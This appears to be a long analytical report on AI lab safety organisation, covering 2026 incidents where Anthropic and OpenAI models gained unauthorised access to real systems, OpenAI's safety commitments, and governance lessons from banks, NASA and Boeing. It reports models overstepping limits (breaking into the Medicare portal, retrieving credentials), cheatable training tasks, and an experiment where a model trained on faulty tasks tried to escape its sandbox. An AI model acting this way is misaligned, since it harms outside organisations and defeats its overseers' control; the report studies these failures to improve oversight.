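Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models had been taking hacking tests in an environment run by another company, where a misconfiguration had left them with internet access. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate in July.

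The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment gave them access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this mismatch may have led the models to treat real systems as part of a simulation. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had no adequate process for checking that a sandbox was sealed. Its staff might have assumed the supplier had checked, while the supplier might have assumed Anthropic would notice any problem in the records. Neither company has said what its staff believed. Either could have tested the connection before starting.

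Monitoring could also have revealed the error. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally used automated tools to review only a sample of records afterwards. It had spent the spring improving its security, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. By its own account, that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

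This counts against the view that bringing engineers and safety work together is enough. Anthropic had mixed its staff more than most companies do, but its safety work concentrated on systems it ran itself. Nobody seems to have been assigned to check whether the same protections applied elsewhere. Anthropic says its internal security posture did not contribute to the incidents, which is fair in that no model broke out of Anthropic's own systems. But the company chose how closely to monitor tests of its models, wherever they took place.

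The main rival explanation is a supplier's mistake. A headline listed alongside ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by the testing company Irregular. If one supplier made similar errors for several labs, the internal structure of any one lab is a less likely cause. The labs would still share responsibility for relying on the supplier's settings without checking them.

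The models' own behaviour is another possible explanation. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident shows that a model can overstep its limits even when nobody is mistaken about whether it can reach the internet.

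Anthropic also described a gap between the people who build training tasks and the people and tools that check them. By spring 2026, the company was producing tasks faster than it could vet them. It paused changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated tools' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

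Anthropic suspects that such faults at least partly caused the incidents. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports a general link between faulty tasks and reckless behaviour, but does not show that the faults reviewers missed caused the three incidents.

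Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that the tasks are solvable, and to monitor each run live. Testers should also tell a model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet access, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be connected. These rules would probably have prevented or shortened the incidents without any change to who reports to whom.

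### Grading the four cases

The grades below describe the role of organisational structure, meaning how the companies divided information, responsibility and authority between groups. "Clearly involved" means the record shows a failure to pass on information or use authority, and that fixing it would probably have changed what happened. "Possibly involved" means such a failure is plausible, but the evidence is second-hand or fits another explanation equally well. "Not shown" means the public record does not establish a structural cause, although one may exist.

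| Case | Grade | Reason for the grade | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Possibly involved | The joint board could not enforce its reviews, and OpenAI's directors relied on the chief executive for news of them. The accounts are second-hand, and Microsoft may simply have ignored the rule. | Records of whether Microsoft's team knew that the test needed approval |
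| GPT-4o update | Not shown | The people who decided to launch had heard the testers' concerns and gave them too little weight. | Evidence that researchers asked for a sycophancy test and could not get it into the launch process |
| Hugging Face attack | Clearly involved in the slow response; not shown for the escape itself | Responders knew about the message board, but leaders handling a related incident a week later did not. | Records of who saw the warnings in May, whom they told, and who approved the restart in July |
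| Anthropic's evaluations | Possibly involved | Responsibility for checking the environment fell between two companies, but a supplier's error explains much of the same evidence. | The agreement between Anthropic and its supplier, or the independent review that Anthropic plans with METR |

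## What goes wrong when policy staff are far from the engineering work?

The best-documented gap in the Hugging Face attack was between two technical groups, but policy staff can also lose touch with engineering work. A lab may then publish a commitment that its engineers cannot carry out, cannot test or never had the resources to meet. Technical facts may also fail to reach the people who speak to governments and the public.

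OpenAI has had well-publicised cases of both. The downward cases are weaker evidence about policy staff than they seem, because chief executive Sam Altman personally made or restated the promises. Outsiders do not know which policy staff or engineers he consulted.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. After resigning as one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike indicated that the team had not received that share because the company was focused on launching products, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*.

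Altman returned to the promise in a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", and presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier. But the original promise was to the team whose leaders had since left, according to a note attached to his post and described in TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI*.

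The percentage stayed the same, but the new version is much easier to meet because a company can count product filters, abuse monitoring and many other things as safety efforts. With a promise to one team, it is clearer whether the company kept it.

To carry out either version of the promise, the engineers who allocate computing power would need to know which total the 20% refers to, over what period, which work counts, and who gets the chips when a launch needs them too. Suppose a lab has 10,000 chips when it makes the promise and 40,000 two years later. At that point, 20% of the original total would give the safety team 2,000 chips, or 5% of what the lab now has, while 20% of the current total would give it 8,000. A policy writer might not notice the difference, but it would determine which experiments the team could run.

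The closest thing to a current figure comes from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who testified to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026. He said the share of computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This suggests that alignment used to get much less, but because the figure covers only alignment, it does not show whether OpenAI meets the promise as Altman restated it.

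OpenAI was also using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search past agent activity for misconduct. People might disagree about whether this counts as safety work or as cleaning up after an accident.

Leike's explanation, that products came first, is more plausible than the idea that the original promise was made in ignorance of engineering. Sutskever, who helped lead the team, was also OpenAI's chief scientist and presumably knew how the company used its computing power. A detailed allocation would not have changed the company's priorities, but it would have made a shortfall obvious within months, without anyone having to resign to make it public.

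### The pledge of employee-level access

On 12 September 2026 Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. ITPro quoted OpenAI as saying the four organisations would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

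The terms vary by assessor. The table draws on Zvi's newsletter, which quotes the announcements at length, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they speak to and may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
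| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only; METR sets its own priorities within agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; approved models, documents and researchers only; no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

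Apollo has no access to internal chat, and it can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

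These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was already a precedent for telling readers what a lab had removed. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

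The pilot, however, falls short of Altman's pledge. An employee can usually ask a colleague a question without prior approval. Zvi adds in his newsletter that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replies that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized", and that its terms balance deep access with security and confidentiality. This is partly fair. "Employee-level access" varies by job, and an engineer and a recruiter can open very different files. A lab can also dismiss an employee who leaks, while an outside assessor's job is to publish.

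The lack of a standard does not explain why OpenAI chose narrow terms for its agreement with METR. In October, METR had proposed a usable definition for experiments on unreleased models: access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreement was narrower than that proposal.

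The best evidence of a gap inside the company comes from Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. In the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and he wrote that nobody had a good answer.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe a similar lack of instructions. They write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face investigation, and they ask for clear rules. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for sharing information improperly, which they deny, so they have a personal interest in showing that the rules were unclear.

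If their account is right, the staff who had to set up accounts, data access and interviews had only a public pledge to work from. But OpenAI's leaders may instead have understood the pledge and later decided to give less. All three former employees see the pilot as a retreat from what Altman promised. OpenAI calls it a first phase and plans a second Transluce assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. The terms of that assessment should help show whether the pilot was a cautious start or a retreat.

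### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an experimental OpenAI model was working on a training task to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

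The model ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about it. After the Hugging Face attack, the company began reviewing old training and evaluation records, and it found the breach during that review. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. This part of the delay was a failure of monitoring, because policy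 staff could not have passed on a fact that the engineers had not discovered, however closely they worked together.

The remaining 29 days matter more here, because OpenAI's security team knew about the breach and the government did not. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for public cybersecurity tip-offs. The agency's security staff first saw the email the next afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent, so slow handling in Australia added to the delay.

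Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He gave its date as 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the tabled papers and OpenAI both put it in June. He said the way OpenAI had notified the government was unacceptable.

Kwon apologised at the parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, Information Age reported. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said people saw the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties", according to a BBC report republished by KBC as *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

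Kwon's second reason fits a failure to pass information upward. Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's website normally report it to an address like the one OpenAI used, and the security team may have seen the breach as that kind of case. A government-affairs employee would probably have seen that an American company had broken into a foreign government's computer system and that ministers needed to hear about it.

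Emails released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show an OpenAI employee sending officials a draft press release and blog post for an announcement in December 2025. OpenAI therefore had staff who dealt directly with the Australian government and could have told it about the breach, but the first notice came from the company's security team.

OpenAI had also begun reporting such incidents to governments elsewhere. On 7 September, three days before the email to Services Australia, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about OpenAI agents hijacking a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, while no American law requires such disclosure. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired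 on 27 August. A company facing a legal deadline also has to decide in advance who will send the report and who must receive it.

The main unknown is when OpenAI's policy staff learned of the breach. The tabled papers came from the Australian government, so they show little about discussions inside OpenAI between 12 August and 10 September. If the security team told nobody who dealt with governments, distance between the groups probably caused much of the delay. If policy staff or lawyers knew in August and chose to wait, closer contact might not have changed their decision. Workload could also explain the delay, since the review covered billions of runs and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. On the public evidence, the choice of address looks like an upward failure, but the cause of the month's delay is uncertain.

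OpenAI waited to send the notice, and it was still inaccurate. The email of 10 September stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have learned this after sending the email, or the people who wrote the email may not have known everything the investigators knew. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

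OpenAI has since changed its rule. Kwon told the inquiry that the company will now notify affected organisations even before it fully understands an incident, and will make sure several parts of a government hear about it. He said OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Real-time monitoring of training runs made this possible, so the improvement depended on engineering as well as on the new rule.

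### Turning a policy sentence into an engineering requirement

Suppose a lab has published the commitment "No release above the threshold without adequate safeguards." Its engineers cannot act on this until somebody defines "release", "threshold" and "adequate". The table shows one way to define these terms for hacking, using illustrative numbers.

| Step | Finished requirement | What policy staff decide | What engineers supply |
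|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can take administrator control of a company's network from outside, without human help | Which harm the commitment should prevent | An ability that leads to this harm and that they can observe |
| Test | The model attempts 50 simulated networks with its safeguards switched off | Which users and uses the test should represent | Realistic networks, suitable tools and checks for cheating |
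| Pass mark | At a success rate of 20% or more, filters must block 99% of harmful requests, and accounts must lock after five blocked requests | How much risk is acceptable | How precise the test is and what filters can do |
| Owner | The head of evaluations runs the test; a named executive outside the launch team approves the release | Who has the authority to approve or refuse | A technical lock that prevents release without approval |
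| Fallback | If the test is late or the safeguards fail, only vetted partners get the model | Who qualifies as a partner and which regulators to tell | A way to enforce the restriction |

Even defining "release" in a lab's commitment takes both policy staff and engineers. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was for internal use only, so a rule about public release would not have covered it. Policy staff who think that danger begins at launch need an engineer to tell them that models can reach outside systems during training. The engineer, in turn, needs their judgment on whether the public would understand the commitment to cover training.

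To choose which capability to test, policy staff start with a harm, such as criminals shutting down small businesses. Engineers cannot safely test for the harm itself, so they propose testing an ability that would make the harm possible. Policy staff should then check that this ability still matches the commitment. For example, a test limited to company networks would miss a model that is good at attacking power stations.

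The test also has to use the right version of the model. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a model, or train it further for their own purposes, which may weaken its refusals. TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reports that former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler criticised the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. A policy writer who did not know that customers could fine-tune models would have no reason to ask for such tests. The model also needs suitable tools during the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots. Such evaluations could miss what a model can do when it runs commands itself.

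A policy writer working alone is most likely to go wrong on the pass mark. Suppose the model takks control of six of the 50 networks, or 12%. The writer might miss that, with so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 24%, so the true rate could be above the 20% threshold. If the model had the same success rate on 200 networks, the interval would be about 8% to 17%. Engineers can explain this and estimate what a larger test would cost. They should not decide by themselves whether an uncertain result counts as a pass, because that decision determines how strict the lab's public commitment is.

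Cheating could change the result too. Suppose the model also got into four more networks, but only by finding answers that the test's designers had left behind by mistake. If the lab counts these as successes, the score rises from 12% to exactly 20% (10 out of 50), and the model needs the extra safeguards. In a real case, METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Engineers can find the cheating in the records, but policy staff should help decide how to count it before anyone knows the score.

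A policy writer who works far from the engineers might publish the fact that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests as proof that the lab's safeguards are adequate. An engineer would probably see at once that repeated attempts weaken this protection. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Locking an account after five blocked requests cuts this to about 5% per account (1 − 0.99^5), but a determined attacker can open more accounts, so the lab would also need to limit new ones.

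The person who owns a decision needs both the authority to make it and a way to enforce it. Policy staff can write a rule that an executive must approve a release, but if any engineer on the launch team can switch the model on, the rule depends on everyone remembering it. To enforce the rule, engineers can make the system block a release until it is approved, but they need policy staff to tell them whose approval counts and what happens when that person is away.

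Staff can most easily agree on a fallback, such as a restricted release, before the lab sets a launch date. Policy staff may favour a restricted release without knowing whether the lab's systems can limit access by customer, and engineers who could limit access may not know that the lab has already promised the model to someone or must first inform a regulator.

A commitment can also include a fallback clause that loosens it. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. To apply this clause, policy staff would have to establish what the rival had released and what they could say publicly, while engineers would have to work out which protections the lab could relax without weakening the others.

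## Should the people who check safety be independent of the engineers or work inside their teams?

Staff who write a lab's safety rules need engineers to help define the terms, but those who apply the rules may later have to tell the same engineers that their model has failed. To do that well, they need to know the engineers' work closely and have little to fear from them.

People who favor independent checkers argue mainly from incentives, while those who favor putting checkers inside engineering teams argue from knowledge and timing. Nobody has published a comparison of the two arrangements in AI labs, so both sides take most of their evidence from banking, spaceflight and aviation.

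### The three lines of defence in an AI company

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors for AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. It describes how a company could divide risk work among people who take risks, people who question them and people who audit both groups.

Engineers and their managers form the first line of defense. At a research lab, the lead researcher on each project is responsible for its risks, managers answer for wider research areas, and an executive such as the chief scientific officer has final responsibility. Everyone in this first line helps identify risks, estimate how likely and severe they are, reduce them and report to the board. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's role between several people because that dilutes responsibility.

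The second line is mainly risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff. They supply expertise the engineers lack, draft policies, and monitor and challenge how the engineers handle risk. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process and reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors, the third line, examine the work of the engineers and the risk managers and report directly to the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on executives for information, so they need someone inside the company who can tell them what the executives have left out.

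Suppose a lab wants to release a model that is unusually good at hacking. The research lead has the model tested and proposes filters. A risk manager asks whether the tests covered fine-tuning by customers, and goes to the chief risk officer if the answer is poor. The internal auditor checks whether such questions ever change a release, and tells the board if they don't.

Schuett's scheme does not give the risk manager the right to stop a release, so a lab that wants an independent veto has to add one. A legal team belongs to the second line of defense in this scheme only if it supports the engineers without making decisions itself.

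A lab also can't create a second line just by giving its safety researchers a new title. Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. He thought companies should generally avoid giving them second-line duties. He wrote this in 2022, before OpenAI had a Preparedness team, so his advice may fit alignment researchers better than today's evaluators.

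The model is popular, but its benefits are largely unproven. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence covered only internal audit and relied on perceptions. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones.

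Critics of the model in banking have described second-line staff who sat too close to profit-seeking colleagues and picked up their appetite for risk, and second-line staff who lacked the skill to challenge those colleagues. Moving the staff further away might help with the first problem but would probably make the second worse. Risk managers may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

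### What American banks show

There are better statistics on independent risk staff at banks than at technology companies. For *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) organised risk management.

The risk management index was based partly on whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was among its five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. A high score therefore meant that the people overseeing risk had rank and the board's attention as well as some independence.

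Banks that scored highly in 2006, just before the financial crisis, held fewer private-label mortgage securities (bundles of home loans not backed by a government-sponsored agency) and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, extended the data to 1995 through 2010. Over that period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) and a higher return on assets afterwards.

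Banks choose their own risk structures, so these results don't prove that the structures caused the lower risk. A cautious board might both hire a powerful chief risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant traits such as a long tradition of caution. They also adjusted for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's incentives, and tried to account for the effect of past risk on later controls. These methods cannot fully rule out that a bank's risk fell because its board became more cautious in the same year it appointed a stronger risk officer.

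Other research suggests that creating a new oversight body achieves little by itself. In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that such a committee can still be valuable because a board may want to understand the bank's risks without wanting to reduce them. *Risk governance*, a study of US banks, found that tail risk was associated with what boards did, particularly whether they adopted practices for setting how much risk the bank would accept.

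The findings are compatible because the index measured the status of risk staff, while Stulz and colleagues looked at whether a committee existed. For a lab, this makes the rank and pay of the head of safety at least as important as having a separate department. The comparison with banks is limited because banks have long records of losses to learn from, while the worst harms a lab could cause may never have happened.

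### Columbia and the call for an independent technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam.

Engineers on a Debris Assessment Team had asked for images of Columbia in orbit so that they could judge the damage, but shuttle managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the damage was dangerous without the images that might have shown it. The board thought that NASA should instead have required managers to show that the shuttle was safe.

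NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. The Shuttle programme still paid for much of their work and decided how much safety support to "buy" from NASA's space centres. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at once, and ran a pre-launch review that covered his own work. As before the Challenger accident, safety staff couldn't do their own detailed analyses.

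After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff at the centres still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors pointed out the funding problem in 1990, but NASA had still not fixed it when Columbia was lost.

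The Columbia board therefore recommended not only a stronger safety office but also an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the Shuttle's schedule or costs. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard analyses and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly even if a part does not meet a standard. More than 3,200 of the Shuttle's most critical hazards had waivers, and over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review.

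The proposal is meant to provide independence without losing technical knowledge, because the people with the right to decide would themselves be engineers. The board had seen a similar division in the US Navy's submarine programmes. It also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit whose engineers independently verify rockets for the US Air Force. Those launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But these figures come from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the two groups of launches probably differed in other ways, such as budgets and types of rocket.

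NASA later introduced an Independent Technical Authority. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues modelled the risks of the new structure in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*. This suggests that even sympathetic experts did not expect the structure to keep working without attention.

### The case for working inside the team

Embedded staff hear about plans sooner and can influence them earlier, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for merging safety with research. For example, an embedded evaluator who hears that the training team plans to give a model internet access can ask for better monitoring before the run begins, instead of learning about it a month later, when it is too late to change the run.

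Hyperdimensional used the space shuttle accidents to argue for spreading safety work through the whole company. It said that safety-focused teams had raised the alarm before both accidents and that NASA had ignored them. A reader replied that this shows the danger of ignoring a safety team, not that a company is safer without one.

The Columbia board found that engineers pressed for images of the shuttle's wing. NASA's official safety staff were present but had little to contribute, so giving them more influence would not have been enough.

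Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that safety engineers need a direct link to decision-makers, channels to most of the organisation, and independence from project management "but not engineering". NASA did nearly the opposite. Its safety engineers depended on project managers for work and money, and their place in the organisation cut them off from the engineers who designed the Shuttle.

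After Challenger, NASA put its new safety group in the quality organisation instead of engineering. Engineers often held quality assurance in low regard, and they came to see safety engineers the same way. Budget cuts weakened the group further, and at times a single safety engineer supported an entire space centre. A safety engineer who disagreed with the programme had to either approve its analysis or argue against people who nearly always knew more.

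Isolation also affected what the safety work covered. By 2001, NASA no longer required Boeing, a Shuttle contractor, to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle. Boeing analysed parts and subsystems separately, which can miss dangers that arise from interactions between parts that each work properly. A safety engineer who takes part in design is more likely to notice such interactions, but only if somebody has asked for that work and set aside time for it.

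Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld drew on official reports, their own experience with NASA and conversations with its current and former safety engineers. They did not compare isolated safety teams with embedded ones. Their evidence is good for showing how a safety function can be both weak and isolated, but it cannot show how much each problem contributed to the failure.

### How checkers come to share the builders' outlook

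Capture happens when checkers gradually adopt the interests and outlook of the people they check. It doesn't require bribery or even a conscious decision, and close contact makes it more likely.

NASA's safety review panel for the Shuttle is an unusually clear example of safety reviewers losing their independence. NASA set up the panel in 1981 with members and a chair from its safety organisations. The Shuttle programme first asked for some of its staff to advise the panel. A few years later they were members, and then they began to lead it. By 2000 programme staff outnumbered the safety engineers, and a member of the programme office chaired the panel, against NASA's rules. NASA also considered taking away the safety engineers' votes, but dropped the proposal after an uproar.

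The panel also stopped reviewing problems that NASA had seen before and believed it understood, including foam strikes. No single step in this history looks outrageous, since a safety panel can reasonably want advice from people who know the vehicle.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a case of capture with more money at stake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on its behalf whether their company's designs meet FAA requirements. These authorised representatives know the aircraft well, which is the main attraction of the system, but the manufacturer still employs them.

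Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and grossly insufficient oversight resulting from "regulatory capture" of the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors, alongside production pressure and a culture of concealment.

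According to AirInsight, the committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA important information that could have made the aircraft safer. Some representatives had raised concerns inside Boeing, so people close to the engineering had noticed those problems, as advocates of embedding would expect, but the regulator did not hear about them.

Boeing had evidence of pressure on these employees before the crashes. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Checkers with that worry are unlikely to report pressure. The survey measured perceptions, and people with complaints may have been more willing to answer. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about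 possible undue pressure on members of the unit (Claims Journal, 2020).

The FAA's own technical experts worked for the government and did not depend on Boeing for their pay, but *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (Axios, 2020) quotes the House committee's finding that FAA managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing". An independent expert can still have no effect if the manager who makes the decision serves the company's interests.

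Democratic staff wrote the House report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as a sign that the regulations were inadequate. Capture also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. Boeing made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond when MCAS activated, and an independent checker who shared those assumptions might have approved the design too.

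### A hybrid, and where it fails

A lab could place safety staff in engineering teams for their daily work while a manager outside research sets their pay and decides their promotions. Someone in that manager's reporting line would also have the authority to decide on releases and risky training runs.

An embedded evaluator would settle most problems by talking to the engineers. If the team refused to fix a serious one, the evaluator would take it to the head of safety, who could withhold approval. The chief executive might still be able to overrule the head of safety, but would have to do so in writing and inform the board. This would change OpenAI's current default, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

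Each organisation in these cases had only parts of the hybrid before its accident, and the missing parts help show what each one is for.

| Arrangement | Contact with the engineering | Who controlled the checkers' pay or budget | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA safety offices before Columbia | In meetings, but isolated from design | Largely the Shuttle programme | Headquarters signed the launch certificate without strong analysis of its own | Largely silent about the foam |
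| Boeing's authorised representatives | Close | Boeing | Checked compliance on the FAA's behalf | Some did not pass on important information |
| FAA technical experts | Outside Boeing | The government | FAA managers could overrule them | Managers overruled them |

These failures support the hybrid only indirectly. They suggest that leaving out one of its parts is dangerous, but an organisation with all of them might fail for other reasons.

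The person with authority to decide also needs some evidence that does not come from the embedded staff. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedded evaluator misses 20% of serious faults and a central reviewer who runs separate tests misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 6% of serious faults will get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If the reviewer just reads the evaluator's report, the lab will still miss 20%. Two people trained in the same field will probably share some blind spots, so the real benefit would be smaller.

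Separate tests take computing power and time. The hybrid also needs more people than a central team. Eight evaluators in a central team can move between models as each one nears release, but under the hybrid, a lab with ten engineering teams needs at least ten embedded evaluators as well as the central reviewers. Few people can do this work, and many of those who can could also earn well as capability researchers. Each embedded evaluator would have two managers, and somebody would have to settle conflicts between the two.

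Keeping an embedded evaluator's pay separate from the engineering team protects the evaluator's independence less than it seems to. A head of safety who rarely sees the evaluator at work will have to ask the engineering manager how the evaluator is doing. The evaluator may also avoid making enemies on the engineering team because they hope to join it one day.

Friendship and shared habits influence people's judgment no matter who pays them. The Columbia board worried that quality staff at the Kennedy Space Center, whom NASA had placed in the division that prepared shuttles for flight, would become too "familiar" with the programme. A lab can limit how long people spend with one team, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors, but it then loses some of what those people have learned.

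Engineers may also leave safety to the evaluator beside them. The three lines model is meant to prevent this, though critics say that sharing responsibility among several people can leave nobody responsible.

If every refusal delays a whole launch and starts a fight with the chief executive, the head of safety will probably save the power to refuse for extreme cases, and colleagues will learn to expect approval. Smaller powers, such as pausing one training run or restricting who may use a model, are easier to use early. They can also lead to needless delays, so a lab should record how often pauses turn out to be false alarms.

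The hybrid is justified mainly for models whose failure could do severe or irreversible harm. For a small change to a product that the lab can quickly withdraw, an embedded engineer and an occasional audit would probably be enough.

### What the law requires

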